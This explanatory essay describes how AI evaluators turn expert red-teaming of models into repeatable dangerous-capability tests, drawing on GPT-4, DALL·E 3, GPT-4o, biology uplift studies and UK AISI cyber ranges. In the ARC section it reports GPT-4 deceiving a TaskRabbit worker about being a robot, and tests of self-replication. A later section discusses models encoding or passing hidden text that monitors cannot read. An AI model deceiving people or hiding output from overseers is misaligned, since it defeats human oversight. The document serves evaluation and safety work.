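# Using open-ended expert probing of AI models to build repeatable tests of dangerous capabilities

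## What the method is and why evaluators combine two kinds of testing

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example in biology, chemistry or computer security. AI companies and government institutes usually run these evaluations before a model's release, and decisions about the release depend partly on the results. One way to build an evaluation is to start by having specialists question a model freely. Evaluators then turn what the specialists saw into a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, and run it on every later model.

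Suppose a company invites a chemist to spend a week with an unreleased language model. The chemist describes dissolving a crude product in hot solvent and leaving the flask to cool overnight, a harmless procedure that failed to produce crystals. The model replies that the chemist probably used too much solvent, and suggests boiling some of it off and cooling the flask again. The advice is correct. The chemist writes it down because students usually get this kind of advice from a supervisor at the bench, and someone attempting dangerous work alone would not have one. Three months later, the company's evaluators want to know whether a new model corrects failed procedures more often than the old one did.

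The chemist's week is an example of *expert probing*, in which specialists question a model in an open-ended way and choose their own lines of inquiry. Expert probing is one form of *red teaming*, the wider practice of testing a system by trying to make it cause or assist harm. The chemist's finding is an *existence proof*, which is evidence that a model can do something at least once, but not of how often it does. If a model corrects a failed procedure with probability p, and the chemist tries n unrelated procedures, the chance of seeing at least one correction is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over thirty tries, that chance is 79% for a model that succeeds 5% of the time and 99.9% for one that succeeds 20% of the time. The chemist would probably have written the same note about either model, even though the second is four times as reliable.

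To compare the models, the evaluators need a *formal test*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that they can repeat on any model. They build it from a *seed*, which is a prompt, conversation or observation from expert probing. Here the seed is the chemist's conversation, and the evaluators use it to write forty descriptions of harmless procedures that failed for different reasons. Their *rubric*, the criteria an answer must meet to earn each score, gives one point for naming the right fault and another for a remedy that would work, so the highest possible score is 80. The old model scores 30. Ten working chemists average 48 without a model's help. This is the *baseline*, the result that people reach without the model or that experts reach on the same task. Before anyone runs the test on the new model, the company commits to a *threshold*, a result fixed in advance at which a developer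 or evaluator must draw a stated conclusion or act. If the new model reaches 48, the company will study what novices can do with it before deciding on release. The new model scores 52, which is above the threshold.

A score of 52 measures the model alone. The study of novices measures *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as a ratio, U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it), where the people without the model still have web search and ordinary documents. If chemistry students average 20 points with a search engine and 50 with the model, U is 2.5. When people cannot do the task at all without the model, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as the one needing the closest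 scrutiny. They also want the model's own score on the same tasks. In the constructed case, the students with the model got 50 and the model by itself got 52, so the students were probably just passing on its answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search only.

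### What each kind of testing can do alone

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, lists "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" as one of its eight lessons. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and evaluators use red teaming and benchmarking to answer different questions.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) finds expert probing useful for new systems when no reliable benchmark exists and developers have too little experience to say what a good one would measure. This was the case with GPT-4 in 2023. Its testers discovered that it could encode text, and OpenAI then built further tests to study that ability. Experts can also follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety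 Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' published safety policies, has a separate criterion for open-ended red teaming by outsiders. It gave one company only 10% on that criterion. The company praised its network of experts for early insights into new capabilities but had not committed to any process for finding new kinds of risk.

Results from open-ended probing are hard to compare. If the company had asked a second chemist to probe the new model, and this chemist had reported three corrections instead of one, the evaluators could not have known whether the model had improved or the chemist had asked better questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that affect what a red team finds, including who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. It adds that a red team's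 failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. Vaccaro and colleagues also criticize reports of red teaming for rarely including a baseline, so readers can't tell whether a search engine would have given the same help as the model.

Formal tests solve the problem of comparison almost by definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes benchmark evaluations in biology as sets of questions or tasks that are easy to repeat, usually automated, and comparable across models. But the forty failed procedures test only what their writers thought to include. If the new model can also spot a fault in a photograph of the flask, or plan a procedure from scratch, the score of 52 does not reflect it. The score also leaves out the back-and-forth of a real conversation, an omission that Zhang considers the main weakness of automated tests of misuse. Written descriptions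 of failures may not even capture skill at the bench, which is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is meant to measure. And once most models score near the top, the test no longer tells them apart, a condition known as *saturation*.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes both kinds of evidence. An outside evaluator, Irregular, gave the company's model private cybersecurity challenges. The model's average success rates ranged from 43% to 60% across the categories of single tasks, and it completed none of the longer scenarios from end to end. Separately, the company ran 1,500 hours of red teaming with two other firms, Handshake and Mercor, in several areas of harm. Anyone who repeats Irregular's challenges on the next model can compare the new percentages with the old ones. The red teaming is harder to compare, because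 the next team could work the same number of hours and look in other places. Reflection also used the failures from earlier rounds to train the model. This is sensible, but it makes them poor test items for that model, because a good answer may show only that the model has seen the question.

### The six steps

The combined method turns the experts' discoveries into tests that evaluators can repeat. It has six steps, and each produces a specific output that the next one uses.

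1. Probe. Experts question the model without a script, within a broad area such as troubleshooting in chemistry. One practitioner in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming, called this the "cold-start": where a field has no data and no template, human experts have to make the first seeds. The product is a set of conversations.

2. Record. The experts write up what they found in a common format. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a record typically holds the prompt and the model's answer (or the whole conversation), the subject area, a risk level on a set scale, and notes on how the expert arrived at that level. The notes matter most for what follows, since they contain the reason why an answer that looks ordinary to a layperson alarmed a chemist. The evaluators now have a file of findings that people who were not in the room can understand and sort.

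3. Select and rewrite. The evaluators choose the findings that are worth following up and turn them into tasks that stand on their own, each with a rubric. One conversation about missing crystals becomes forty failed procedures. From here on the tasks and the rubric stay the same for every model.

4. Grade. Existing models take the test, and so do people. Human graders score the answers, or an *autograder* does, which is a language model that scores answers against a rubric. This step yields the scores of known models and a baseline, the 30 and the 48 of the constructed case.

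5. Set a threshold. With those figures in hand, the developer decides which score on the next model will call for action, and what the action will be. Then the new model takes the test. The outcome is a score together with a conclusion to which the developer has already bound itself.

6. Check the test against fresh expert judgment. Experts who had no part in writing the test question the new model freely and read a sample of its graded answers. If they think the model much better or worse than its score suggests, the evaluators repair the test. Anything new that the experts notice goes into the records as a possible seed.

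The developer needs to set the threshold before seeing the new model's score. Otherwise, it can always pick one that the model has not reached. Evaluators may be more tempted to skip the fresh expert judgment, because it brings back the expense that the formal test was supposed to save. Ahmad and colleagues say that external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and give this as a reason to build repeatable evaluations from it wherever possible. But a mistake in the rewriting will recur on every model, and the scores alone will not reveal it.

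### An older design with the same logic

Social scientists have long worked in this order when they lacked a questionnaire for their subject. Creswell (2006), in *Designing and Conducting Mixed Methods Research*, calls it the exploratory sequential design and recommends it when no measuring instrument exists, the important variables are unknown, or there is no theory to guide the work. In the variant closest to AI testing, researchers explore a topic with a few participants, use what they hear to write a questionnaire's items and scales, then give it to a larger group and check that it measures what it should. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* gives the example of a study of prescribing by hospital pharmacists, in which the researchers interviewed 27 people, grouped the answers into themes, and used the themes to build a survey with a sample of 274. The difficulties that Creswell lists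 also apply to AI testing. The work takes a long time, and the researchers have to decide which interview findings will become questions and show that the resulting scores are valid and reliable. AI testing has the further difficulty that the model the experts probed may be out of date before the formal test is ready, whereas hospital pharmacists change little between the interviews and the survey.

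### Three origins of a test

A finished test is a list of tasks with a rubric, and you can't tell from the list where the tasks came from. They may come from probing a model, from experts' knowledge of their field, or from analyzing how harm could occur. People in the field loosely call all of these tests expert-built, but they are based on different evidence and go wrong in different ways.

A test seeded by probing starts from something a model did. The forty failed procedures, for example, exist because a model corrected one. Such a test is tied to real behaviour and can cover abilities that nobody would have thought to include, but it also favours whatever the old model happened to be good at. If evaluators reuse the conversations in which the old model did best, they select for its lucky answers, and its score on those items will overstate its ability in any comparison with the new model.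 Fresh variants of the task reduce this bias.

Experts can also write a test without questioning any model. A chemist might turn the mistakes that students make every year into problems. Zhang describes 322 questions that virologists with doctorates developed on the practical know-how of virology laboratories. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 107 tasks that 14 subject experts wrote and then reviewed among themselves. These tests can cover a field evenly, and they do not depend on the quirks of one model. But the experts have to guess what will separate a strong model from a weak one, and a question that is hard for a doctoral student may be easy for a model trained on most of the published literature.

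The remaining origin of a test is a threat model, a structured account of how a harm could come about. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023) breaks this down into what information is dangerous, how people would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would need to be. An analyst working only from a threat model lists the stages of a harmful project, notes that one requires troubleshooting, and commissions troubleshooting tasks, whether or not any model has shown that skill. The Frontier Model Forum sorts part of its biological testing by such stages. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, requires a threat model to define such a capability, and fixes one adversary and one scope before measuring anything.

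A threat model gives every task a stated connection to harm, which a chemist's interesting observation may lack. But the test can be no more precise than the threat model behind it. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers to see how they described the person misusing a model. A few gave details such as education, time and money. Others gave only a label, "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some described nobody. An evaluator who starts from a vague policy cannot tell whether the tasks should be within reach of a student or of a professional team.

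In practice, evaluators mix these origins. Anthropic first drew up threat models with its experts, then had the experts probe the model, and only then developed quantitative tests. Government institutes have chosen their own orders for these steps. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected more than 7,000 candidate items by writing prompts from web research, by red teaming and by searching existing benchmarks. They linked the items to a scheme of tasks and queries they had already set out in a companion paper. They then removed duplicates, judged how well each item could reveal uplift and checked its quality, which left 1,010 items, about one in seven. Items from red teaming had to pass the same filters as the rest, so a striking response from a model was not enough to put an item in the test.

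## The first cases at AI companies: GPT-4, image and voice models, and biology

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to question it that month. It had no pool of candidate test items to filter when testing began. OpenAI reported the experts' findings in the *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and safeguards and was published in March 2023 as part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

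### GPT-4 before its release

The work involved more than 50 experts in fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI began with a guess about which areas carried the most risk, had the experts test those, and adjusted the plan as findings came in. It ran further rounds as it added safeguards, so the experts saw several versions of the model. These included GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few safeguards, and forerunners of GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public. OpenAI did not focus on the base model, which was trained only to predict the next word, because the experts had trouble getting it to show the behaviour they were looking for.

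In four weapons-related fields (nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical), testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. They finished their research faster with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to people without scientific training. But the testers also found that many answers, especially long ones, were vague, impractical or wrong, and they could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of source code but did poorly at writing programs to exploit them. One tester connected the model to chemistry tools and, starting from a leukaemia drug, used it to find similar compounds for sale.

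The comparison with search engines was an early attempt to measure uplift. But OpenAI did not say how many questions the testers asked or how much time they saved on average, so nobody can repeat the comparison on another model. The chemistry result comes from a single tester and shows only that such a result is possible. OpenAI warned that it had hand-picked the examples in the card and that the expert testing "is not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It also said its choice of testers was biased. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought its recruiting probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

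Alongside the experts' work, OpenAI built automatic tests. It gave the model prompts meant to elicit hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice, and used classifiers and human reviewers to judge the answers. OpenAI says the experts helped it decide which automatic tests to build, and reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. These tests measure how readily a model produces forbidden text, whereas the experts' main finding on weapons was about how much faster a person could do research with the model's help. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, and the evaluators would still not know what it could do. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on some of the testers' prompts, which made those prompts less useful for testing it, as with the failures that Reflection trained on.

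### The tests of autonomous replication

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, had a narrower assignment than the other experts. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could make more money, set up further copies of itself and become more robust. It tested the model on tasks that included installing an open-source language model on a new server, making a sensible overall plan, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

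In one of these tasks, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This is another existence proof, because the model got through one step by deceiving someone. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the whole task.

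That negative result is weak evidence about the released model. ARC could not fine-tune the model it tested (train it further for the task), and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either. A stronger version will probably succeed at a task that an early version can do, but it may also succeed at tasks the early version failed.

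ARC's work was closer to a formal test than most of the expert probing, because another evaluator could give a later model the same tasks. But the card includes no success rates or scoring rule for them, so there is no earlier score to compare with the later model's.

### Findings that became tests

Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Any programmer can reverse Base64, but people who monitor a model by reading its output have reason to care whether it can write things they cannot read. The finding led OpenAI to build evaluations of a broader question, whether two models could pass a hidden text between them. One model encrypts or compresses a text, and another tries to recover it. A program can compare the recovered text with the original, so the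 test needs no expert graders. Ahmad and colleagues give no results from these evaluations.

The published account is fuller for DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in October 2023. When people use it through ChatGPT, a language model turns their request into a detailed prompt for the image generator. Testers found gaps in the safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' own. A classifier, also based on GPT-4, then scored the step before image generation by checking whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to comply with policy.

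OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives a different account of where the prompts came from. It lists early users' requests and synthetic prompts from GPT-4 as the main sources, and does not mention the testers' prompts. The accounts can both be true if GPT-4 based its synthetic prompts on the testers' prompts, but an outsider still cannot tell how much of any given test came from the testers' work.

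Two results in the same card show how a test can miss a problem that people had already noticed. Testers and early users had seen the model produce images of public figures whom the prompt hadn't named. OpenAI wrote a test of 500 synthetic prompts that requested public figures. With the early version of DALL·E 3, 2.5% of the images contained one, and with the release version none did. OpenAI then ran 500 less explicit prompts from early users, which had been likely to produce public figures before, and about 0.7% of them still did.

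The other result concerns a classifier that detects sexual images. OpenAI scored it by the percentage chance that it ranks a randomly chosen offending image above a randomly chosen harmless one. On a set of images labelled as red-team data, the first version of the classifier scored 98.4 and the last 98.8. On images from early users, the score rose from 63.7 to 85.1. Because the first version was already near the maximum on the red-team set, that set alone would have given OpenAI little reason to keep working on the classifier.

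For GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, OpenAI recruited more than 100 testers who between them spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from March to June 2024, with 10 people in the first phase and 65 in each of the last two. In rare cases during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company responded by training the model on a few approved voices and building a classifier that stops the conversation if the output voice departs from the approved one.

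To test the classifier, OpenAI used recordings of other voices, including clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The classifier caught every meaningful departure. In English, 96% of the clips it flagged were departures (a precision of 0.96). The seed led to a test of the safeguard that OpenAI can rerun on each new version of the classifier. The test does not measure how often the model imitates its users, and OpenAI reports in the card only that this was rare.

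OpenAI made more direct use of testers' data in March 2025, for the image generator in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). It ran the outside testers' prompts through the finished system and measured how often the system avoided forbidden output and how often it correctly went ahead with permitted requests. With only the prompt and image filters on, the rates were 95.5% and 94.1%. When the chat model could also refuse, the first rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. A tester looking for harmful images would probably have noticed the drop in unsafe output but not the rise in wrongful refusals.

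The practice continues in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes regression tests that check that a new model resists attacks found in earlier testing periods. Another fixed test uses prompts that other AI models wrote to attack earlier GPT models. Two of OpenAI's earlier models refused less often than Astra on this test, which OpenAI says was to be expected from the way it chose the prompts. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from that choice. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

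### From biology probing to a controlled study

The testers' findings on biology led to a much larger study. The testers had shown that GPT-4 could supply information relevant to biological threats, but it was unclear whether this helped anyone who already had the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) cites the GPT-4 testing as background and reports a controlled study of that question. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the study's five research tasks, one for each stage of a threat model, rather than taking them from the testers' conversations.

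The study's participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts who had GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students got the standard one. A grader with a doctorate in virology scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader provided a third check.

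| Mean gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The study also measured innovation, time and perceived difficulty, and each added comparison makes it more likely that researchers will find a difference by chance. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups allow as many as 50 comparisons, which would lower the usual level of 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction.

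OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift", which describes the averages fairly but may understate the uncertainty. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI noted that the usual statistical methods are designed to limit false alarms, while in a test for danger a missed effect may do far more harm. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its chosen threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

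The study neither confirmed nor refuted two of the testers' impressions from 2023. The testers had saved hours in some cases. The study found no time savings, but its tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so savings of that size were impossible. The testers' work had also suggested that people without scientific training would benefit most, but in the study the experts gained more than the students. This comparison is hard to interpret because the experts had the version without refusals, while some of the students spent part of their time trying to get past refusals. Outsiders cannot rerun the study under equal conditions because OpenAI withheld the list of tasks and the full rubrics to avoid spreading dangerous information.

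These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 without browsing or other tools, and OpenAI has reached different conclusions about later models. In June 2025 its executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the high-risk class of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software, as "High" in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could provide meaningful help. It did the same with gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had responded to an inconclusive result in 2024 by calling for more research, but for these later models it turned on the safeguards without waiting for a conclusive result.

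### Anthropic's biology project

Anthropic described its own biology project in July 2023, six months before OpenAI's study. It had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over half a year. The company and the experts defined their threat models first, which gave them a standard for judging the answers they got. Causing harm usually requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer was not enough to establish a danger. The experts worked through a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to the public product.

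Anthropic reports that the models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. Such answers were infrequent in most but not all of the areas the experts studied, and larger models appeared more capable. The company judged that its models probably gave a bad actor only a little more help than the internet did, but that this extra help was growing fast and could become a real danger within two to three years. It also found that changes in training reduced harmful answers and that filters made it harder to collect several pieces of expert-level information.

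Statements about frequency and model size go beyond existence proofs, and Anthropic says it developed quantitative evaluations during the project, but it published no tasks, scores or error margins from them. It called the details highly sensitive and shared findings with governments and other AI developers instead. The secrecy is reasonable, but readers have to take the company's word for what the experts saw and how well the evaluations captured it. Anthropic also said it wanted to test future models repeatedly by measuring how much faster people work towards harm with a model than with a search engine. OpenAI made a similar comparison once, in a study the following January.

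### What the public record leaves out

Neither company has said how many of its experts' findings became formal tests. Ahmad and colleagues write that the GPT-4 findings helped guide "some quantitative evaluations" and that OpenAI built tests for "selected subdomains" of DALL·E 3. For GPT-4o, OpenAI mentions "several". None of these accounts gives the total number of findings, so readers can't tell whether the tests cover most of what the experts noticed or almost none of it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says the company checks testers' data for quality before reusing it, but not how much passes. Ackerman and colleagues did publish such a figure for their biological benchmark, keeping about one in seven candidate items.

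OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, lists six areas in which testers gave especially useful feedback and separately lists quantitative evaluations, so the two can be roughly compared. Both lists include unfounded guesses about people in photographs. Testers had seen early versions fall back on stereotypes when asked to choose between people, and an automatic evaluation measures how often the model refuses such questions. Medical advice and scientific proficiency are among the six areas but have no evaluation of their own, even though medically trained testers had seen the model give both right and wrong answers to the same question about a medical image. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may have thought the model's unreliability was already clear, since it declared this version unfit for any medical use.

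The published examples suggest that findings are easiest to convert into repeatable tests when a clear rule covers them. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI begins sorting testers' examples by asking whether an existing policy covers them and whether the model broke it. A clear rule supplies part of the scoring method, because a test can record whether the model refused or whether it used an approved voice. The published scores for public figures in images and for unapproved voices are of this kind. The range of accents in the GPT-4o testers' recordings also helped OpenAI check whether the model does equally well on standard benchmarks for different speakers, but those benchmarks already had answer keys. The finding that GPT-4 shortened research on weapons had no such rule behind it, and OpenAI needed 100 participants, five new tasks and a team of expert graders to follow it up in biology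 alone.

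## Choosing the order of work: how government institutes combine experts and tests

OpenAI and Anthropic started with experts and built tests from some of their findings. A developer can work in this order because it has its own model for months before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests many companies' models, often has access to a new model for only a short time. The approach it published in February 2024 put automated tests first and experts second.

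### Three possible orders

Evaluators can start with expert probing, start with automated tests, or alternate between the two. Suppose an institute has ten working days to check a new model in ten areas, and the model has one worrying new ability in one of them. The institute has two teams of experts, and each team needs five days to probe one area. If the teams start at once and choose areas blindly, they cover four areas and have a 40% chance of including the right one. If the institute instead spends the first three days running automated tests in all ten areas, each team has time to probe only one. The teams choose the two areas where scores rose most. If the right area is among those two 80% of the time, testing first doubles the chance that experts probe it.

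That gain depends on how good the tests are. If they identified the right area less than 40% of the time, the experts would do better choosing at random, and real experts can probably choose better than that. Gaps in the tests also persist from one model to the next. If no task touches an ability, experts who follow the scores will keep looking elsewhere, while experts who choose their own areas may miss it this year but happen upon it the next.

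In a repeated loop, the institute uses both tests and expert probing on every model. Some experts investigate the test scores while others choose their own lines of inquiry, and their findings become tasks for the next model. This closes gaps in coverage over time, but the institute has to keep paying for both kinds of work. Whenever it changes the tasks, it also has to rerun older models to compare them with the new one.

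| | Experts first | Automated tests first | Repeated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for every model | High at the start, then low for each model | Highest overall |
| Speed | Weeks | Days, once the tasks exist | Days for scores, weeks for the rest |
| Coverage | Few areas, in depth, including surprises | Many areas, but only abilities the task writers foresaw | Many areas, with surprises added later |
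| Risk of steering experts towards what is already measured | Low | High | Depends on how much time experts have for free probing |

### The UK approach of February 2024

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, set out its order of work in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It starts with automated question sets, which it calls "broad but shallow tools", to get a first indication of what a model can do. Experts from many fields then use the results to decide which capabilities to probe. Uplift studies in key areas come next. AISI also planned separate tests of agents, systems that carry out longer tasks using tools such as a web browser.

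This order suited a small organisation with many models to test. AISI had about two dozen researchers and said it could not evaluate every model companies released. It chose models by their estimated risk, using clues such as how much computing power went into training. A fixed question set let it compare different companies' models with little extra work.

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's cybersecurity tests, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI bet early on automated tests partly because it often had only a short time to test a model before its release. Evaluators can write and check automated tasks before they have the model, but experts can't begin probing until it arrives. AISI later began documenting and approving its experiments, and drafting the report of the results, before starting work on a new model.

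The reversal is only partial, because experts still start the work by writing the questions, though they draw on knowledge of their field rather than on something they saw a model do. Before the government's AI summit in November 2023, for example, specialists at the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into stages and discrete tasks, then scored language models on each task against expert performance. AISI concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. The scores were the specialists' own judgements, and the study had no baseline of people working without a model.

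Two other findings from the same period show what each kind of evidence can add. AISI compared language models with web search and found that both often gave users about the same information. In some cases, though, a model could coach people and help them fix problems in a way that a search engine could not. Models were also wrong often enough that they might set a novice back. AISI gave no figures for any of this, so a reader can't tell how often the models gave useful advice. In a separate scored test of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose steeply, from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023, but the test didn't measure whether correct answers would help anyone do anything. The finding about coaching bears directly on that question.

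AISI (2024) published its first technical results in May of that year, based on scored questions and tasks. The institute recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request, answered a question correctly, or completed a task. An autograder scored some answers, and where necessary AISI compared the autograder's scores with human graders' scores on a subset.

### Tests that decide when experts are needed

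In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* organised the work into three tiers. The first is automated testing in many areas, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If a model seems to have improved on the previous best in a worrying area, AISI moves to the second tier, which takes another one to two weeks. Staff work by hand to draw out the model's abilities, examine individual successes and failures, and bring in some expert red teaming. A large jump in ability or a worrying result leads to the third tier, with full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

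Resource-intensive work therefore goes to the models that seem to need it most. But a model that needs all three tiers could take more than a month to test, which may be longer than a company is willing to wait. AISI was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar version of the model. This would allow more time but raise the same problem ARC had with GPT-4.

AISI described the tiers as a pilot and an ideal it had not yet reached. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and said it was still unclear how well lower-tier results could substitute for higher-tier ones. It worried most about false negatives, in which a dangerous model gets a low score. Under the tier system, such a model might never reach the experts who could correct the mistake.

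AISI's experts probed models in two ways. In *scenario-based probing*, they checked whether a model could help with fairly well-defined steps of a particular scenario. In *goal-based probing*, they started with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explored how far the model could get. Goal-based probing is closer to the chemist's week, since the experts decide as they go along which abilities to examine. Scenario-based probing ties the findings more closely to a threat model but makes unexpected findings less likely. AISI usually tested each scenario only once, so a success showed that the model could help, but a failure was only weak evidence that it couldn't.

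AISI's process began with automated tests, but what it learned from people could also feed back into those tests. It used uplift studies to find out what level of ability was worrying, so that it could track that level with cheaper automated tests. For threat models involving an inexperienced person, it suggested seeding tests with prompts from recordings of novices using AI systems.

A month later, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that AISI had evaluated 16 models. They said AISI used the same combination of automated benchmarks, scenario-based sessions with specialists, and uplift studies with people such as novices or computer science students, and that no single test was enough. They did not say which methods produced which findings, so their account does not show how much each method contributed.

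By then AISI's cybersecurity team had already moved past question sets and, according to Ghanem, gone straight to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden on a vulnerable computer. A program can grade these by checking the text. When a model failed, staff could learn more through what they called task-based probing, in which a person gave the model hints and watched what help it needed to reach a solution. They also set aside time for open-ended probing, because a specialist will think of things to try that no existing test covers. Ghanem said that this could produce at most a qualitative result, such as a reason to investigate further, but that the team did not want to miss it.

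### Joint tests with the United States

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. They published joint pre-release evaluations of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

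Joint work gives the institutes another reason to prefer scored tasks, because two teams can run the same tasks and compare results. In July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was behind the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. It compares the models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit, and reports 95% confidence intervals.

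Institutes can also use repeated scores to track trends. That same month, AISI reported that two recent open models performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### Simulated company networks

Ghanem noted that people publish solutions to public capture-the-flag challenges, that most challenges use only one operating system, and that few include the monitoring a real company would have. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to work through many connected steps, and designed them around the threats it wanted to study. Ghanem suspected that few suitable ranges existed because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks.

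The tasks came from threat models and security expertise, much of which AISI bought from outside. AISI thanks SpecterOps, an American security company, on the company's sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. This work doesn't require experts to probe a model first, so the ranges belong with the tests that experts write from knowledge of their field and of how harm occurs.

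In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results of a later version, which also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range by December.

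| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

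With so few runs, small differences mean little. If both versions of Claude Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 out of 10 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The change on Zero Energy, from no solutions to a solution in every completed run, is far too large to be explained by chance.

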